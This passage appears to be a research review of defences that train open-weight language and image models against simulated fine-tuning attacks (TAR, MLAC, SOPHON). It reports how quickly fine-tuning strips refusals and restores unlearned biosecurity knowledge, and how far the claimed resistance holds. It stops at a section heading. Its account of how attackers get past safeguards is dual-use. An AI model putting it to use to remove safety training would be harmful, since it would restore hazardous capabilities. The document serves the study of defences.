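# Does tamper resistance learned against short simulated attacks hold against longer and different ones?

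## Training a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks

Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard built into an AI model survives deliberate changes to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can filter what users send and receive and withdraw a version that turns out badly, but it loses both abilities if it publishes them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters the public can download, and stresses that a company can open a closed model later but cannot reverse the release. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found the model excessively sycophantic. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and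 colleagues, 2026) points out that no rollback is possible for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month.

Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune them, and a short run is usually enough to remove the developer's safeguards. One family of defences simulates this attack during training. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the model for a few dozen steps, measures how well the attack worked, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack works less well next time. Real attackers can train for longer or use different methods, so these defences are useful only to the extent that the resistance carries over to those attacks.

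### What fine-tuning does

A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, and its loss is a number for how badly it predicts. Training is a loop that lowers the loss. The trainer runs a batch of text through the model, computes the loss, and then computes the gradient, which gives for every weight how the loss would change if that weight rose a little. Then all the weights move slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One round of this is a gradient step:

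θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, and the formula above is the simplest such rule. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, keeps running averages of past gradients and gives each weight its own step size. A schedule varies the learning rate over the run. A warmup schedule starts with tiny steps and lets them grow.

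Fine-tuning is this same loop applied to a model that has already finished its main training, with far less data. Full-parameter fine-tuning changes every weight. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices, whose product is added to a large weight matrix. Together, the thin matrices hold a small fraction of the numbers in the large one. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) counts such adapters among the methods that have made tampering possible for people with little computing power.

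### Why ordinary safeguards come off so quickly

The most common safeguard is refusal training, which fine-tunes a model to decline harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that the refusal is mostly at the beginning of the reply. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When they forced the base version of the model, which has had no safety training, to open its replies with a stock refusal phrase, harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. So much of the safety in these models came from the first few tokens of the reply, which fine-tuning can easily change. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps,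 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

Newer models are also vulnerable. In 2026, Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight models and got past the refusals of every one. The most harmful attack on each model scored above 0.74 on a scale of harmful compliance from 0 to 1, and lowered the model's score on a test of general ability by at most a tenth.

Unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model rather than teach the model to refuse. The developer uses two bodies of text: a forget set covering the knowledge to be removed, and a retain set covering the abilities to be kept. The standard test of whether the knowledge is gone is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four options, so blind guessing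 scores 25%. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge rather than weapon recipes, because Li and colleagues reasoned that a model ignorant of these would also be ignorant of the more dangerous material. They acknowledge that a high score is weaker evidence that a model is dangerous, since the model may still be unable to combine the pieces into a usable plan.

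For an open-weight model, a low score on release day matters much less than post-attack accuracy, the score after somebody has fine-tuned the model to get the knowledge back. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model in most of the experiments on simulated attacks, scores 70.5% on the biosecurity questions with no defence, so its post-attack accuracy has a range of about 45 points between chance and full recovery. The undefended scores in chemistry and cybersecurity are 47.8% and 46.4%, so the range there is only about half as wide, and a ten-point rise covers roughly twice as large a share of it.

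By this measure ordinary unlearning does badly. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and then attacked the results, with no fine-tuning run longer than 16 steps. RMU, the method Li and colleagues had introduced alongside the benchmark, pushes the model's internal activations on forget-set text towards a random direction. It brought the biosecurity score down to 26%, and the strongest tampering attack brought it back to 57%. Another method, Erasure of Language Memory, went from 24% to 71%, which is complete recovery. On six of the eight methods a single gradient step restored more than 25 points. One step can hardly teach a model virology, so most of the knowledge must have been there all along. (In fairness to RMU, Li and colleagues had recommended unlearning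 chiefly to providers of closed models.)

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer a geometric account of why the knowledge comes back so fast. A model's activations on the forget set vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along many others. Unlearning mostly moves the activations along the few dominant directions, and those are the ones that further fine-tuning restores first. In a linearised analysis they find that the share of the change an attacker undoes along a given direction is about

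1 − exp(−c · σ² · T)

where σ² is the variance along that direction, T the number of attack steps and c a constant. Where σ² is large, the expression gets close to 1 within a few steps. Where it is small, the attacker needs many. A linearised model of a neural network is only an approximation, but the measurements agree with it: along dominant directions the attack often reversed more than 90% of the change. On the cybersecurity questions RMU had taken Llama-3.1-8B from 57.6% to 28.7%, and relearning took it back to 54.6%. The attacker in that test trained on one part of the forget set and sat questions from the other part, so memorised answers can't explain the rebound.

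Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that a practical defence can only make removing them sufficiently onerous. It is therefore useful to ask how much work a defence adds for an attacker.

### How TAR works

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) described the aim as task blocking, which means increasing the data and computing needed to adapt a model to a harmful task until an attacker would rather start from scratch. It used meta-learning, which trains a model while taking into account how further training will change it. Meta-learning normally looks for starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly. Henderson and colleagues instead looked for starting weights from which it learns one particular task slowly, and tested the approach on a small BERT-style text model. *Tamper-Resistant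 Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to large language models. Its method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), remains the best-known of its kind.

TAR begins with a safeguard that doesn't need to be tamper-resistant itself. For blocking knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues used one they call Random Mapping. It assigns each token a fixed random vector and trains the model to align its internal states on forget-set text with those vectors, while keeping its usual predictions on ordinary text. On its own, Random Mapping lowers the biosecurity score to 27.3%, but their fine-tuning attacks bring it back up to 61.6% on average.

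Then comes the tamper-resistance training. It has an inner loop, which is the simulated attack, and an outer loop, which is the defender's own series of updates. One outer step goes like this:

1. Draw an attack at random from a fixed set of training attacks.
2. Run it on the current weights. That means fine-tuning a copy for up to K steps, where K is the training horizon.
3. Test the attacked copy on forget-set text held out from the attack, using a tamper-resistance loss that is low when the attack has failed.
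4. Compute a second loss, the retain loss, on the weights as they were before the attack.
5. Update the starting weights to lower both losses, and throw the attacked copy away.

In symbols, the defender looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

E is the average over attacks drawn from the training set. The tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, is computed on attack(θ), the weights after the attack, whereas ordinary safety training computes its loss only on θ. When the goal is to block knowledge, L_TR is low if the attacked model's next-token predictions on the forbidden subject stay close to uniform guessing. When the goal is refusal, L_TR is low if the attacked model is still more likely to refuse than to give a harmful answer.

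L_retain preserves the model's usefulness. It adds the usual prediction loss on retain-set text to a penalty on how far the model's hidden states on that text have drifted since the start of the outer loop. Without this term, training could achieve tamper resistance by making the model useless, since a model with random weights is perfectly tamper-resistant, as Tamirisa and colleagues remark. The two λ's set the relative weight of resistance and usefulness. In biosecurity, the tamper-resistance term had a weight of 4 and the retain term a weight of 1, and the heavier weight on resistance reduced the model's general ability somewhat.

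Computing the exact gradient of the post-attack loss with respect to the starting weights would require differentiating through every step of the attack, which is infeasible for a model with billions of parameters. TAR instead uses a first-order approximation, which takes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it directly to the starting weights. This treats the attack as adding the same change to the weights wherever it starts.

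Running many separate attacks for each outer update would take too much compute, so TAR runs one and measures the tamper-resistance loss at points along the way, for example every fourth step. Each point counts as the end of a shorter attack, so the model learns resistance to attacks of many lengths, but none longer than K steps.

### What the training attacks covered

In the biosecurity experiments K was 64, and the training set held six attacks, which combined three choices of text with two learning rates. Two of these choices were different collections of forget-set biology text. The third began with harmless retain-set text and switched to forget-set text at a random point. Tamirisa and colleagues added it after attacks of that type had broken earlier versions of the defence. The six attacks were otherwise the same, with AdamW as the optimiser, one batch size, no warmup, and full-parameter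 updates with no adapters.

The outer loop ran for 750 steps on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. At one simulated 64-step attack per outer step, that makes about 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning. During training, the defender never measured what happens after the 64th step of an attack.

### Three ways out of the training range

A test attack can differ from the training attacks in length, training procedure or data. Each difference is a distribution shift between the attacks used to train the defence and those used against it after release.

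Length is the easiest difference between training and test attacks to quantify. If a test attack takes T steps, T/K measures how far it goes beyond the training horizon K. With K at 64, T/K is about 8 for an attack of 500 steps, 16 for one of 1,000, and 78 for one of 5,000. The last two are the ends of the range that Tamirisa and colleagues gave as a reasonable budget for the attacker they had in mind. The ratio is a crude measure because it ignores the size of the steps, and 500 steps at a very low learning rate may move the weights less than 64 at a high one.

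An attack's procedure includes the optimiser, the learning rate and its schedule, the batch size, and whether the attacker updates all parameters or trains a low-rank adapter. All of these affect how the weights change, even when the text is identical. An attack's data is the text the attacker trains on, which may come from a source the defender never had or be unrelated to the blocked subject. Attackers can also alter a model without fine-tuning, for instance by pruning weights, but Tamirisa and colleagues used only fine-tuning attacks to train and test TAR.

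Claims about how many fine-tuning steps a defence can withstand deserve particular suspicion. Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which Casper and colleagues observe that papers on tampering defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside red-teamers put the state of the art at several hundred.

The three shifts are also hard to separate in practice. Tamirisa and colleagues' main biosecurity test consisted of 26 attacks, each run for 500 steps. Two changed only the length of a training attack. Sixteen changed the optimiser, learning rate, schedule or batch size, and two used low-rank adapters. Of the remaining six, two used biology text absent from training, two used only retain-set text, and two used a different mixture of retain and forget text. If one of the 24 altered attacks succeeds, its success could be due to the alteration or the extra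 length. The closest thing to a control is the two attacks that changed only the length.

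## Early evidence from BERT and image models

Before TAR, two groups trained models against simulated fine-tuning, using models small enough to attack many times. Henderson and colleagues used a tiny text model, and Deng, Pang and colleagues used image models in *SOPHON* (2024). Both defences held up against test attacks far longer than those used in training. But when Deng and colleagues extended three of their test attacks, two recovered most of the blocked ability.

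### Blocking one task in a small text model

Henderson and colleagues applied their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), to BERT-tiny, a very small member of the BERT family of language models, which people mostly fine-tune to classify text. They used professional biographies labeled with the subject's profession and gender. The model had to stay good at identifying professions while becoming useless as a starting point for learning to identify gender. With the original text, a model with random weights learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples, so pre-training would have given little advantage for MLAC to remove. Henderson and colleagues therefore replaced all pronouns with "they" or "their", which made the task hard enough for pre-training to help.

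MLAC has an inner and an outer loop, like TAR, but its simulated attacker improves along with the defence. In the inner loop, the attacked copy trains to identify gender, with a classification layer on top. The outer loop raises the copy's loss on gender, averaged over the K steps, while lowering the original model's loss on professions. It also adjusts the attacker's learning rate and the classification layer's starting weights to help the attack. In a task with two possible answers, a model that is always wrong still contains the information, and an attacker can recover it by swapping the labels. MLAC avoids rewarding such a model by recalibrating the attacked copy's predictions before scoring them.

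The test attacker had a limited number of examples and 50 trials to search for the best learning rate, batch size, number of steps and choice of layers to freeze. Henderson and colleagues repeated the whole search six times, with different random seeds and subsets of the data. They also let the attacker choose its settings using the full evaluation set, which is more data than an attacker with few examples would be expected to have.

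They measured success by comparing the blocked model with a model that had no pre-training at all. For n examples,

advantage(n) = best score from the released weights − best score from random weights

where both attackers get the same search budget. If the advantage is zero or negative, the released model saves the attacker no data. MLAC brought it to about zero at every dataset size they tried. The blocked model could still classify professions, and did so better than ordinary BERT-tiny after fine-tuning on few examples, though MLAC had trained on that task.

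Henderson and colleagues then varied the number of inner-loop steps, K, testing 0, 4 and 16. With K at 0, the method simulates no fine-tuning and reduces to an older technique that removes information from the model's existing representations. This had no visible effect on what an attacker could achieve. With K at 16, an attacker who could fine-tune for up to 1,000 steps (a T/K of up to 62.5) did about as well as one starting from random weights. This was the first sign that resistance learned against short attacks could carry over to much longer ones. Tamirisa and colleagues cite it alongside their own finding that a larger K gives TAR longer resistance.

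The MLAC result is weaker evidence about attack length than the ratio suggests. An attacker with few examples spends most of a long run training on the same ones again, so extra steps may add little regardless of the starting weights. Henderson and colleagues acknowledged that with plentiful data even a randomly initialised model might learn the task, and that the benefit of pre-training would then be the computation it saves. They defined a measure of that saving but left measuring it to later work. MLAC therefore showed that a defence could make an attacker need more data, but not whether an attacker with enough data could overcome the defence by training for longer.

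### SOPHON's headline results

Deng and colleagues also aimed to leave an attacker no better off than starting from scratch. Their method, SOPHON, alternates between updates that suppress the results of simulated fine-tuning and updates that maintain performance on the original task. The simulated attacks ran for 50 steps and always used Adam, the optimiser from which AdamW derives, but their learning rates and batch sizes varied randomly over wide ranges.

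Training can diverge if the defender simply raises the usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. The gradient of this loss with respect to the correct class's raw score is p − 1, which is largest in magnitude when p is near 0, so the updates stay large even as the defence succeeds. Deng and colleagues instead lowered −log(1 − p), whose gradient is p and therefore shrinks towards 0 as the defence succeeds. Another version pushed the predictions towards equal probability for every class, much as TAR later did with next-token predictions. They saw no instability with either version across more than 200 uses.

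Simply reversing the attacker's loss, as MLAC does, also has a problem resisting long attacks. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried it on a language model, the attacker's loss exploded in the first few steps but stayed low later.

In the main experiment, Deng and colleagues pre-trained CAFormer, an image classifier with 54 million parameters, on ten easy classes of photographs. The forbidden task was classifying CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten other classes, where random guessing is right 10% of the time. The defender got half of the CIFAR-10 training images and the attacker got the other half. The attacker trained for 20 epochs, or passes through its data, which came to 5,000 iterations and a T/K of 100.

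After the attack, the protected model's accuracy on the forbidden task was between 10.4% and 15.2%, depending on which layers the attacker reset and trained. A model trained from scratch reached 62.7%, and the undefended model reached about 85% when the attacker trained all its layers. A model protected by an earlier defence, which lowered accuracy on the forbidden task without simulating fine-tuning, recovered to more than 84%, so the simulation made a large difference. The simulation-based defence reduced accuracy on the original task only slightly, from 99.6% to 96.2%.

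The result also held across other models and tasks. Five network designs stayed at or below about 18% on CIFAR-10, and none of five forbidden datasets went above 20%. Deng and colleagues also trained an image generator to resist learning to produce faces. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning, its loss was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a generator trained from scratch. But the loss had started at 0.990 and was still falling when the test ended.

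### Thirty more epochs

The default test attacks used Momentum, a simpler optimiser than Adam, which the simulated attacks used. Deng and colleagues also repeated the CIFAR-10 attack with four other optimisers, and continued three of the runs for another 30 epochs, until training converged. These longer runs lasted 50 epochs of 250 iterations each, or 12,500 iterations in total, which gives a T/K of 250. The table gives the protected model's accuracy in per cent, along with that of the two comparison models at epoch 20.

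| Optimiser | Epoch 10 | Epoch 15 | Epoch 20 | Epoch 50 | From scratch | Undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 10.2 | 10.9 | 10.6 | not run | 62.2 | 85.0 |
| Nesterov | 10.1 | 10.9 | 10.4 | not run | 62.6 | 84.9 |
| Adagrad | 9.9 | 12.0 | 22.2 | 49.8 | 64.2 | 84.6 |
| Adadelta | 17.6 | 31.4 | 56.4 | 78.8 | 64.4 | 87.3 |
| Adam | 10.0 | 23.2 | 50.2 | 75.6 | 63.5 | 89.9 |

The Adadelta result fits a defence that fails against unfamiliar optimisers, but the Adam result needs another explanation, because every simulated attack used Adam. The test's default learning rate and batch size were also among those SOPHON had trained against, and the attacker's images, though new to the defence, came from the same dataset. The large remaining difference was that the simulated attacks stopped after 50 steps. The attacker's late recovery with Adam, which by epoch 50 had closed about four-fifths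 of the gap between guessing and the undefended model's score, therefore shows the defence failing because the attack ran longer. Most later experiments don't isolate the effect of length as well.

Two of the optimisers the defender never simulated, Momentum and Nesterov, made no progress, so an unfamiliar attack isn't necessarily stronger. The number of steps is also a poor guide to an attack's strength. In a separate test with small batches, the protected model was still at 9.9% after the attacker made 20,000 updates (a T/K of 400), four times as many as Adam needed to reach 50%.

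Adagrad's average was 49.8%, but the standard deviation over repeated runs was 32.4 points, against 0.6 for Adadelta and 1.6 for Adam. Scores can hardly fall below 10% or rise much above 80%, so a spread that wide means that some runs recovered most of the ability while others stayed close to guessing. An attacker who can run the attack several times needs only one run to work, so the average overstates the defence's strength.

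### Ten times the effort

Deng and colleagues reported the extended runs themselves, and pointed out that recovery took 40 to 50 epochs, compared with three or four for training from scratch. By their figures, the attacker put in about ten times the effort to gain 10.1% to 13.4% over training from scratch.

This comparison is flawed because the two attackers end up with different models. Training from scratch with Adam had reached 62.7% by epoch 5 and was at 63.5% by epoch 20, so more of the same training would probably never have reached the 75% that the other attacker got by continuing to train the protected model. SOPHON's own definitions count a result between training from scratch and fine-tuning the original model as a partial success for the attacker, and the conference reviewers listed the same point among their concerns.

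Still, with Adam, the undefended model reached 87.4% after one epoch, while the defended one needed at least 40 times as much training to reach a somewhat worse result. That has some value if the aim is to increase the compute an attacker needs, although 50 epochs on a model of this size doesn't take much.

### What a shorter test would have shown

After 2,500 iterations of the Adam run, Deng and colleagues measured an accuracy of 10.0%, with no variation between repeated runs. If they had stopped there, a reader would have concluded that the defence blocked the task completely, even against attacks 50 times longer than the simulated ones. Accuracy had been flat since the first epoch, so there was no sign in the earlier measurements that this conclusion would be wrong.

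By 12,500 iterations, the protected model was 12 points ahead of the model trained from scratch, so an attacker who cared about final accuracy was better off fine-tuning the protected model. Most of the tests stopped at 5,000 iterations, however, when the protected model scored 50.2% and the model trained from scratch scored 63.5%. A reader of those results would have seen that the defence was weakening but could reasonably have thought that an attacker was better off training from scratch. The abstract gives the same impression by stating that fine-tuning a protected model takes at least as many resources as training from scratch.

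So a test supports claims only about attacks up to its own length, even if the curve is flat. In SOPHON, Deng and colleagues extended only the three runs that were already rising, so we don't know what Momentum or Nesterov would have done by epoch 50. They also didn't extend the tests on other network designs. On one of these, ResNet-50, accuracy was low but still rising at epoch 20, having gone from 11.0% after the first epoch to 12.6%, 13.9%, 15.7% and finally 16.7%.

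### Later tests on image models

Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025), in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, tested SOPHON independently, with attacks of up to 50 epochs. Fine-tuning the whole model raised accuracy on the forbidden images from 24.8% to 72.9%. Training only the last layer failed, as it had in the original tests. They concluded that defences like SOPHON need a lot of training and may still fail against fine-tuning they were not trained against.

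This agrees with the extended runs but isn't a clean replication. Hong and colleagues used an older and simpler network, VGG-13, and their version of the defence was weaker even before the attack, leaving accuracy on the forbidden images well above the 10% expected from guessing. It also did more damage to the permitted task, where accuracy was 69.5%, compared with 88.2% for an ordinary model. Part of the recovery may therefore reflect a defence that never worked properly on that network. The retest also doesn't isolate the effect of a longer attack, because other things changed too.

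Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about image models in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*. They found that four later defences still overfit to the attacker they had trained against.

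## Language models: how long TAR's resistance lasts

In the August 2024 version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that TAR resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps, about 78 times as long as the simulated ones. In the final version, published at ICLR in 2025, they claimed resistance to hundreds of steps. Between the two versions, they found a fault in how their code loaded the data for the attacks.

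The evidence consists of curves of the attacker's loss during an attack and WMDP scores taken after it. The curves are more useful for judging how long the resistance lasts, because a final score can't show whether the defence was about to fail.

### A loss that stops falling

One curve, which is in both versions, shows an attack on the biosecurity model over 1,000 steps, a T/K of about 16. The attacker's loss never went below 7, and after about 200 steps it reached a plateau, where it stayed high and more training didn't lower it. Tamirisa and colleagues ran the same attack on a model treated with LLMU, an unlearning method that involves no simulated attacks. On that model, the loss took fewer than 20 steps to reach what they call the recovery region, the range they associate with recovered knowledge.

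A loss of 7 is very high for a language model. It means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of e⁻⁷, or about 1 in 1,100. Guessing uniformly among the 128,256 tokens in Llama-3's vocabulary would give a loss of ln(128,256), or about 11.8. After 1,000 steps of training on biology text, the attacked model did better than uniform guessing but still predicted that kind of text very poorly.

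The simulated attacks stopped at step 64, but resistance to this one attack lasted much longer, so most of the plateau is resistance that the defender never directly trained for.

### Why the loss and the score can disagree

An attacker wants usable knowledge. The loss and the WMDP score both measure that indirectly, but they measure different things, so either can improve without the other.

A model can have a high loss and still score well on a multiple-choice test, because the score depends only on which of the four options the model ranks highest. Suppose a model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.0009 and each of the wrong letters 0.0003. Its loss on that token is about 7, as high as on the plateau, but it still gets the question right.

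The reverse is probably more common. Most of the tokens in a biology paper are ordinary words, punctuation and stock phrases. Relearning how such papers are written will greatly lower a damaged model's loss, but may not restore the facts needed to answer the questions. Tamirisa and colleagues say that a loss in the recovery region often, but not always, comes with recovered WMDP scores.

The loss also favours TAR in particular, because TAR's outer loop trains the model to make nearly uniform predictions after an attack, which is close to training it to have a high loss. The multiple-choice questions are a more independent check, because the defender didn't optimise for them. But Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) observed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that accuracy on these WMDP questions is sometimes uncorrelated with whether a model has really unlearned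 certain kinds of weapons knowledge.

### The fault in the data loading

The August version had 28 biosecurity attacks. Twenty-six ran for 1,000 steps, and the other two ran for 5,000 steps on biology text that the defender hadn't used. The average score after an attack was 31.3%, and Tamirisa and colleagues reported that accuracy stayed near chance under nearly all 28.

The fault concerned the order of the training text in the attacks. Fine-tuning goes through a dataset in small batches, normally after shuffling it, and a number called the random seed determines the shuffle. The order affects the result because each gradient step starts from the weights left by the previous one.

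A fair test attack should present its training text in an order that the simulated attacks didn't use. Tamirisa and colleagues discovered that the orders in their test attacks had been a subset of those in the simulated ones. When a test attack used the same text as the simulated attacks, the defence had already been trained against that text in that order. The tests varied the optimiser, the learning rate and much else, but none used a new data order, which any real attacker would do without thinking.

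This mistake is easy to make, and *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, discloses a related one. Its training code used the random seed to set the initial weights but not to shuffle the data. The three supposedly independent runs in each group therefore went through the data in the same order, and the reported spread between runs left out one of the main sources of randomness. Fixing this took one line of code. The error affected only the error bars in that paper, but the order of the data was part of what TAR's defence had to generalise over.

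After correcting the fault, Tamirisa and colleagues cut the attacks to 500 steps, repeated each with three seeds, and reduced their claim.

| Biosecurity tests | August 2024 version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 28 | 26 |
| Steps per attack | 1,000, or 5,000 for two of them | 500 |
| Longest attack as T/K | 78 | 8 |
| Budget assumed for the attacker | 1,000 to 5,000 steps | 500 steps |
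| Score before the attack | 24.0% | 28.1% |
| Average score after the attack | 31.3% | 35.2% |
| Claimed resistance | Up to 5,000 steps | Hundreds of steps |

The rise from 31.3% to 35.2% is not a reliable measure of the error's size, because too many other things changed. The defended model itself is different, as the scores before the attack show. In both versions, the average attack added about seven points to those scores, although the later attacks were at most half as long.

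The scores of the other defences changed too. Two of the unlearning baselines, Max Entropy and Min Posterior, have the same scores before the attack in both versions, so they are presumably the same models. Their average biosecurity scores after an attack rose from 60.1% to 65.8% for Max Entropy and from 57.2% to 66.0% for Min Posterior. Neither method simulates attacks, so neither could have benefited from earlier exposure to the test orders. Something else must have made the later tests harder on average, even though they were shorter. Hossain and colleagues complain that results across papers on tamper resistance are hard to compare because the attacks, threat models and metrics differ so much. In this case, even the results in two versions of the same paper are hard to compare.

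The fault also doesn't obviously explain the 5,000-step results. Those attacks used text that was absent from the defence training, so the defence can't have been trained on it in any order. But the final version has no attacks of that length, with or without the correction. Its 26 attacks fall into the same categories as the August ones, without the two long runs. The final version therefore doesn't support the original headline claim, but it doesn't show that the claim was false either.

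### Five orders of the same text

In the final version, Tamirisa and colleagues also address the fault directly by plotting five runs of an attack that differ only in the shuffle seed. All five runs stayed on a plateau until about step 500, then varied widely.

The flat 1,000-step curve therefore shows what can happen at a T/K of 16, but the same text in a different order may give a quite different result. The five runs agree at a T/K of 8, so the evidence for resistance at that length is much better. I would limit the claim to that length, as the final version does.

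Five runs that agree are still limited evidence that TAR resists an attacker who can choose the data order. Suppose one order in ten would break the plateau before step 500. There would be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that five random runs all missed such an order, but an attacker who tried 20 random orders would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one. Qi and colleagues independently reran TAR's attacks before the final version of the paper appeared, and they also found that the results depended on the data order.

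In the final version, Tamirisa and colleagues assume that the attacker has at most 500 steps, which is also where the five curves separate. They were right to narrow the claim made in August to what the tests support, but doing so doesn't reduce the resources of real attackers. A budget of 500 steps is small compared with the defender's simulated attacks, which totalled about 48,000 steps, 96 times as many.

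### Longer simulated attacks

If short simulated attacks give resistance to attacks about eight times as long, simulating longer ones might extend that resistance. Tamirisa and colleagues trained models against simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then attacked each model for 1,000 steps using biology text held out from the defence training. The attacker's loss plateaued for every model, and the plateau tended to be higher and last longer when the simulated attacks were longer. They concluded that resistance improves with the length of the simulated attack, and chose 64 steps as a compromise between resistance and the computation required.

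The direction of the effect is believable, particularly as Henderson and colleagues had seen something similar in their small text model. Its size is much less certain, and the size decides whether the remedy is affordable. Suppose that the length of the plateau, P, follows a power law:

P = c · Kᵃ

If a K of 64 gives a plateau of 500 steps, the K needed for 5,000 steps depends on a. If a is 1, the plateau grows in proportion to K, so K would have to be 640. If a is ½, K would have to be 6,400. With 750 outer steps, training would take 480,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning in the first case and 4.8 million in the second.

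Four values of K are too few to choose between such possibilities, or to show that a power law is the right form. They cover only a factor of eight, and the plateau might stop growing at some larger K. The comparison also uses only one kind of attack, and the five-seed test showed that the shuffle alone can make a large difference after step 500. A larger K also gives the defence more training in total. With the same number of outer steps, a K of 64 involves eight times as many simulated steps as a K of 8, so some of the improvement could come from the extra training rather than the length of each attack.

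These runs may also date from before the correction. The final version still identifies the attack by a number that fits the August list and not the final one, so at least the description is left over from August.

### What the averages hide

The final version's average scores best summarise how TAR does at a T/K of 8. The biosecurity scores are shown below, in per cent. The two defences listed just before TAR are versions of MLAC and SOPHON that Tamirisa and colleagues adapted to language models. Retained ability is the score on a broad multiple-choice test of other subjects.

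| Defence | Retained ability | Biosecurity before attack | Biosecurity after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| LLMU | 65.5 | 29.9 | 61.3 |
| Adapted MLAC | 49.1 | 31.2 | 50.6 |
| Adapted SOPHON | 27.2 | 24.0 | 28.3 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

The average attack recovered 86% of the gap between the defended and undefended scores on RMU, compared with 17% on TAR. After the attacks, TAR's score fell slightly to 27.1% in chemistry and rose from 23.6% to 28.6% in cybersecurity. TAR resisted the attacks much better than ordinary unlearning did in all three subjects.

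An average of 35.2% could mean that every attack recovered about seven points, or that four or five of the 26 attacks recovered everything and the others recovered nothing. The second defence would be much worse, since an attacker would use one of the attacks that worked. The August results were closer to that pattern. Scores were near chance for nearly all attacks, but the two that used low-rank adapters succeeded.

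The average also includes two attacks, out of 26, that trained only on retain-set text. Nobody trying to recover the knowledge would choose these attacks. They are useful for checking that such training doesn't undo the safeguard by accident, but their low scores pull down an average that readers may take as a measure of resistance to determined attackers.

TAR's resistance was less durable when Tamirisa and colleagues used it to protect refusals, again with simulated attacks of 64 steps. The test attacks made ten passes through 541 harmful conversations, which is roughly 170 or 340 steps depending on the batch size, or a T/K of about 3 to 5. Attempts to get past the model's refusals succeeded 31.4% of the time before these attacks and 63.9% afterwards, compared with 72.5% for the attacked model without TAR. Most of the protection was therefore gone at a lower T/K than the 8 that the biosecurity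 model withstood.

Two differences may explain this. The test conversations came from a different dataset than the one used in the simulated attacks, and the tamper-resistance loss used for refusals doesn't necessarily flatten the attacker's loss. Either way, the number of steps that TAR withstands in one application is weak evidence of how many it will withstand in another.

### The cost in general ability

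Making the biosecurity model resistant with TAR lowered its retained ability from 67.3% to 54.7%. Guessing also scores 25% on this test, so the model lost about 30% of its margin over chance. RMU lowered retained ability by less than two points. With TAR, the chemistry model fell from 68.2% to 56.5% and the cybersecurity model from 68.2% to 60.7%.

The adapted SOPHON had a better biosecurity score than TAR after the attacks, but its retained ability was barely above guessing. Tamirisa and colleagues tuned it heavily but never got a usable model.

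Part of the damage from TAR comes from its initial safeguard. In the August experiments, Random Mapping alone lowered retained ability to 59.7%, and training against simulated attacks lowered it further to 54.9%. The defender can reduce the loss by giving less weight to tamper resistance. When Tamirisa and colleagues lowered that weight from 4 to 1, retained ability was 62.5%, but the average biosecurity score after an attack rose from 31.3% to 40.8%. These figures predate the correction, so the size of the trade-off may have changed.

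Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge in the final version that attacking the model reduces its retained ability further. This makes a low WMDP score harder to interpret. The model may lack the blocked knowledge specifically, or the attack may have made it worse at answering questions of any kind. The attack fails in both cases, but in the second the resistance may last only until further training repairs the general damage.

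Legitimate users can still fine-tune a TAR model to some extent. In the August version, 800 steps of training on economics text raised the biosecurity model's economics score from 56.7% to 64.2%, while its biosecurity score stayed at 24.0%. This training used a much lower learning rate than most of the attacks, so the result is better evidence that the model can still learn harmless subjects than that its safeguard survives 800 steps of fine-tuning.

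## Why the attacker's loss stays high

TAR's simulated attacks last 64 steps, but in the 1,000-step test described above the attacker's loss was still flat at the end. Such a long plateau is strong evidence of resistance if something in the model keeps hindering the attack at every step. But the loss would also stay flat if the first few steps broke the model and the attacker spent the rest of the run training a broken network, in which case the plateau is only weak evidence.

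### Raising the loss and flattening it

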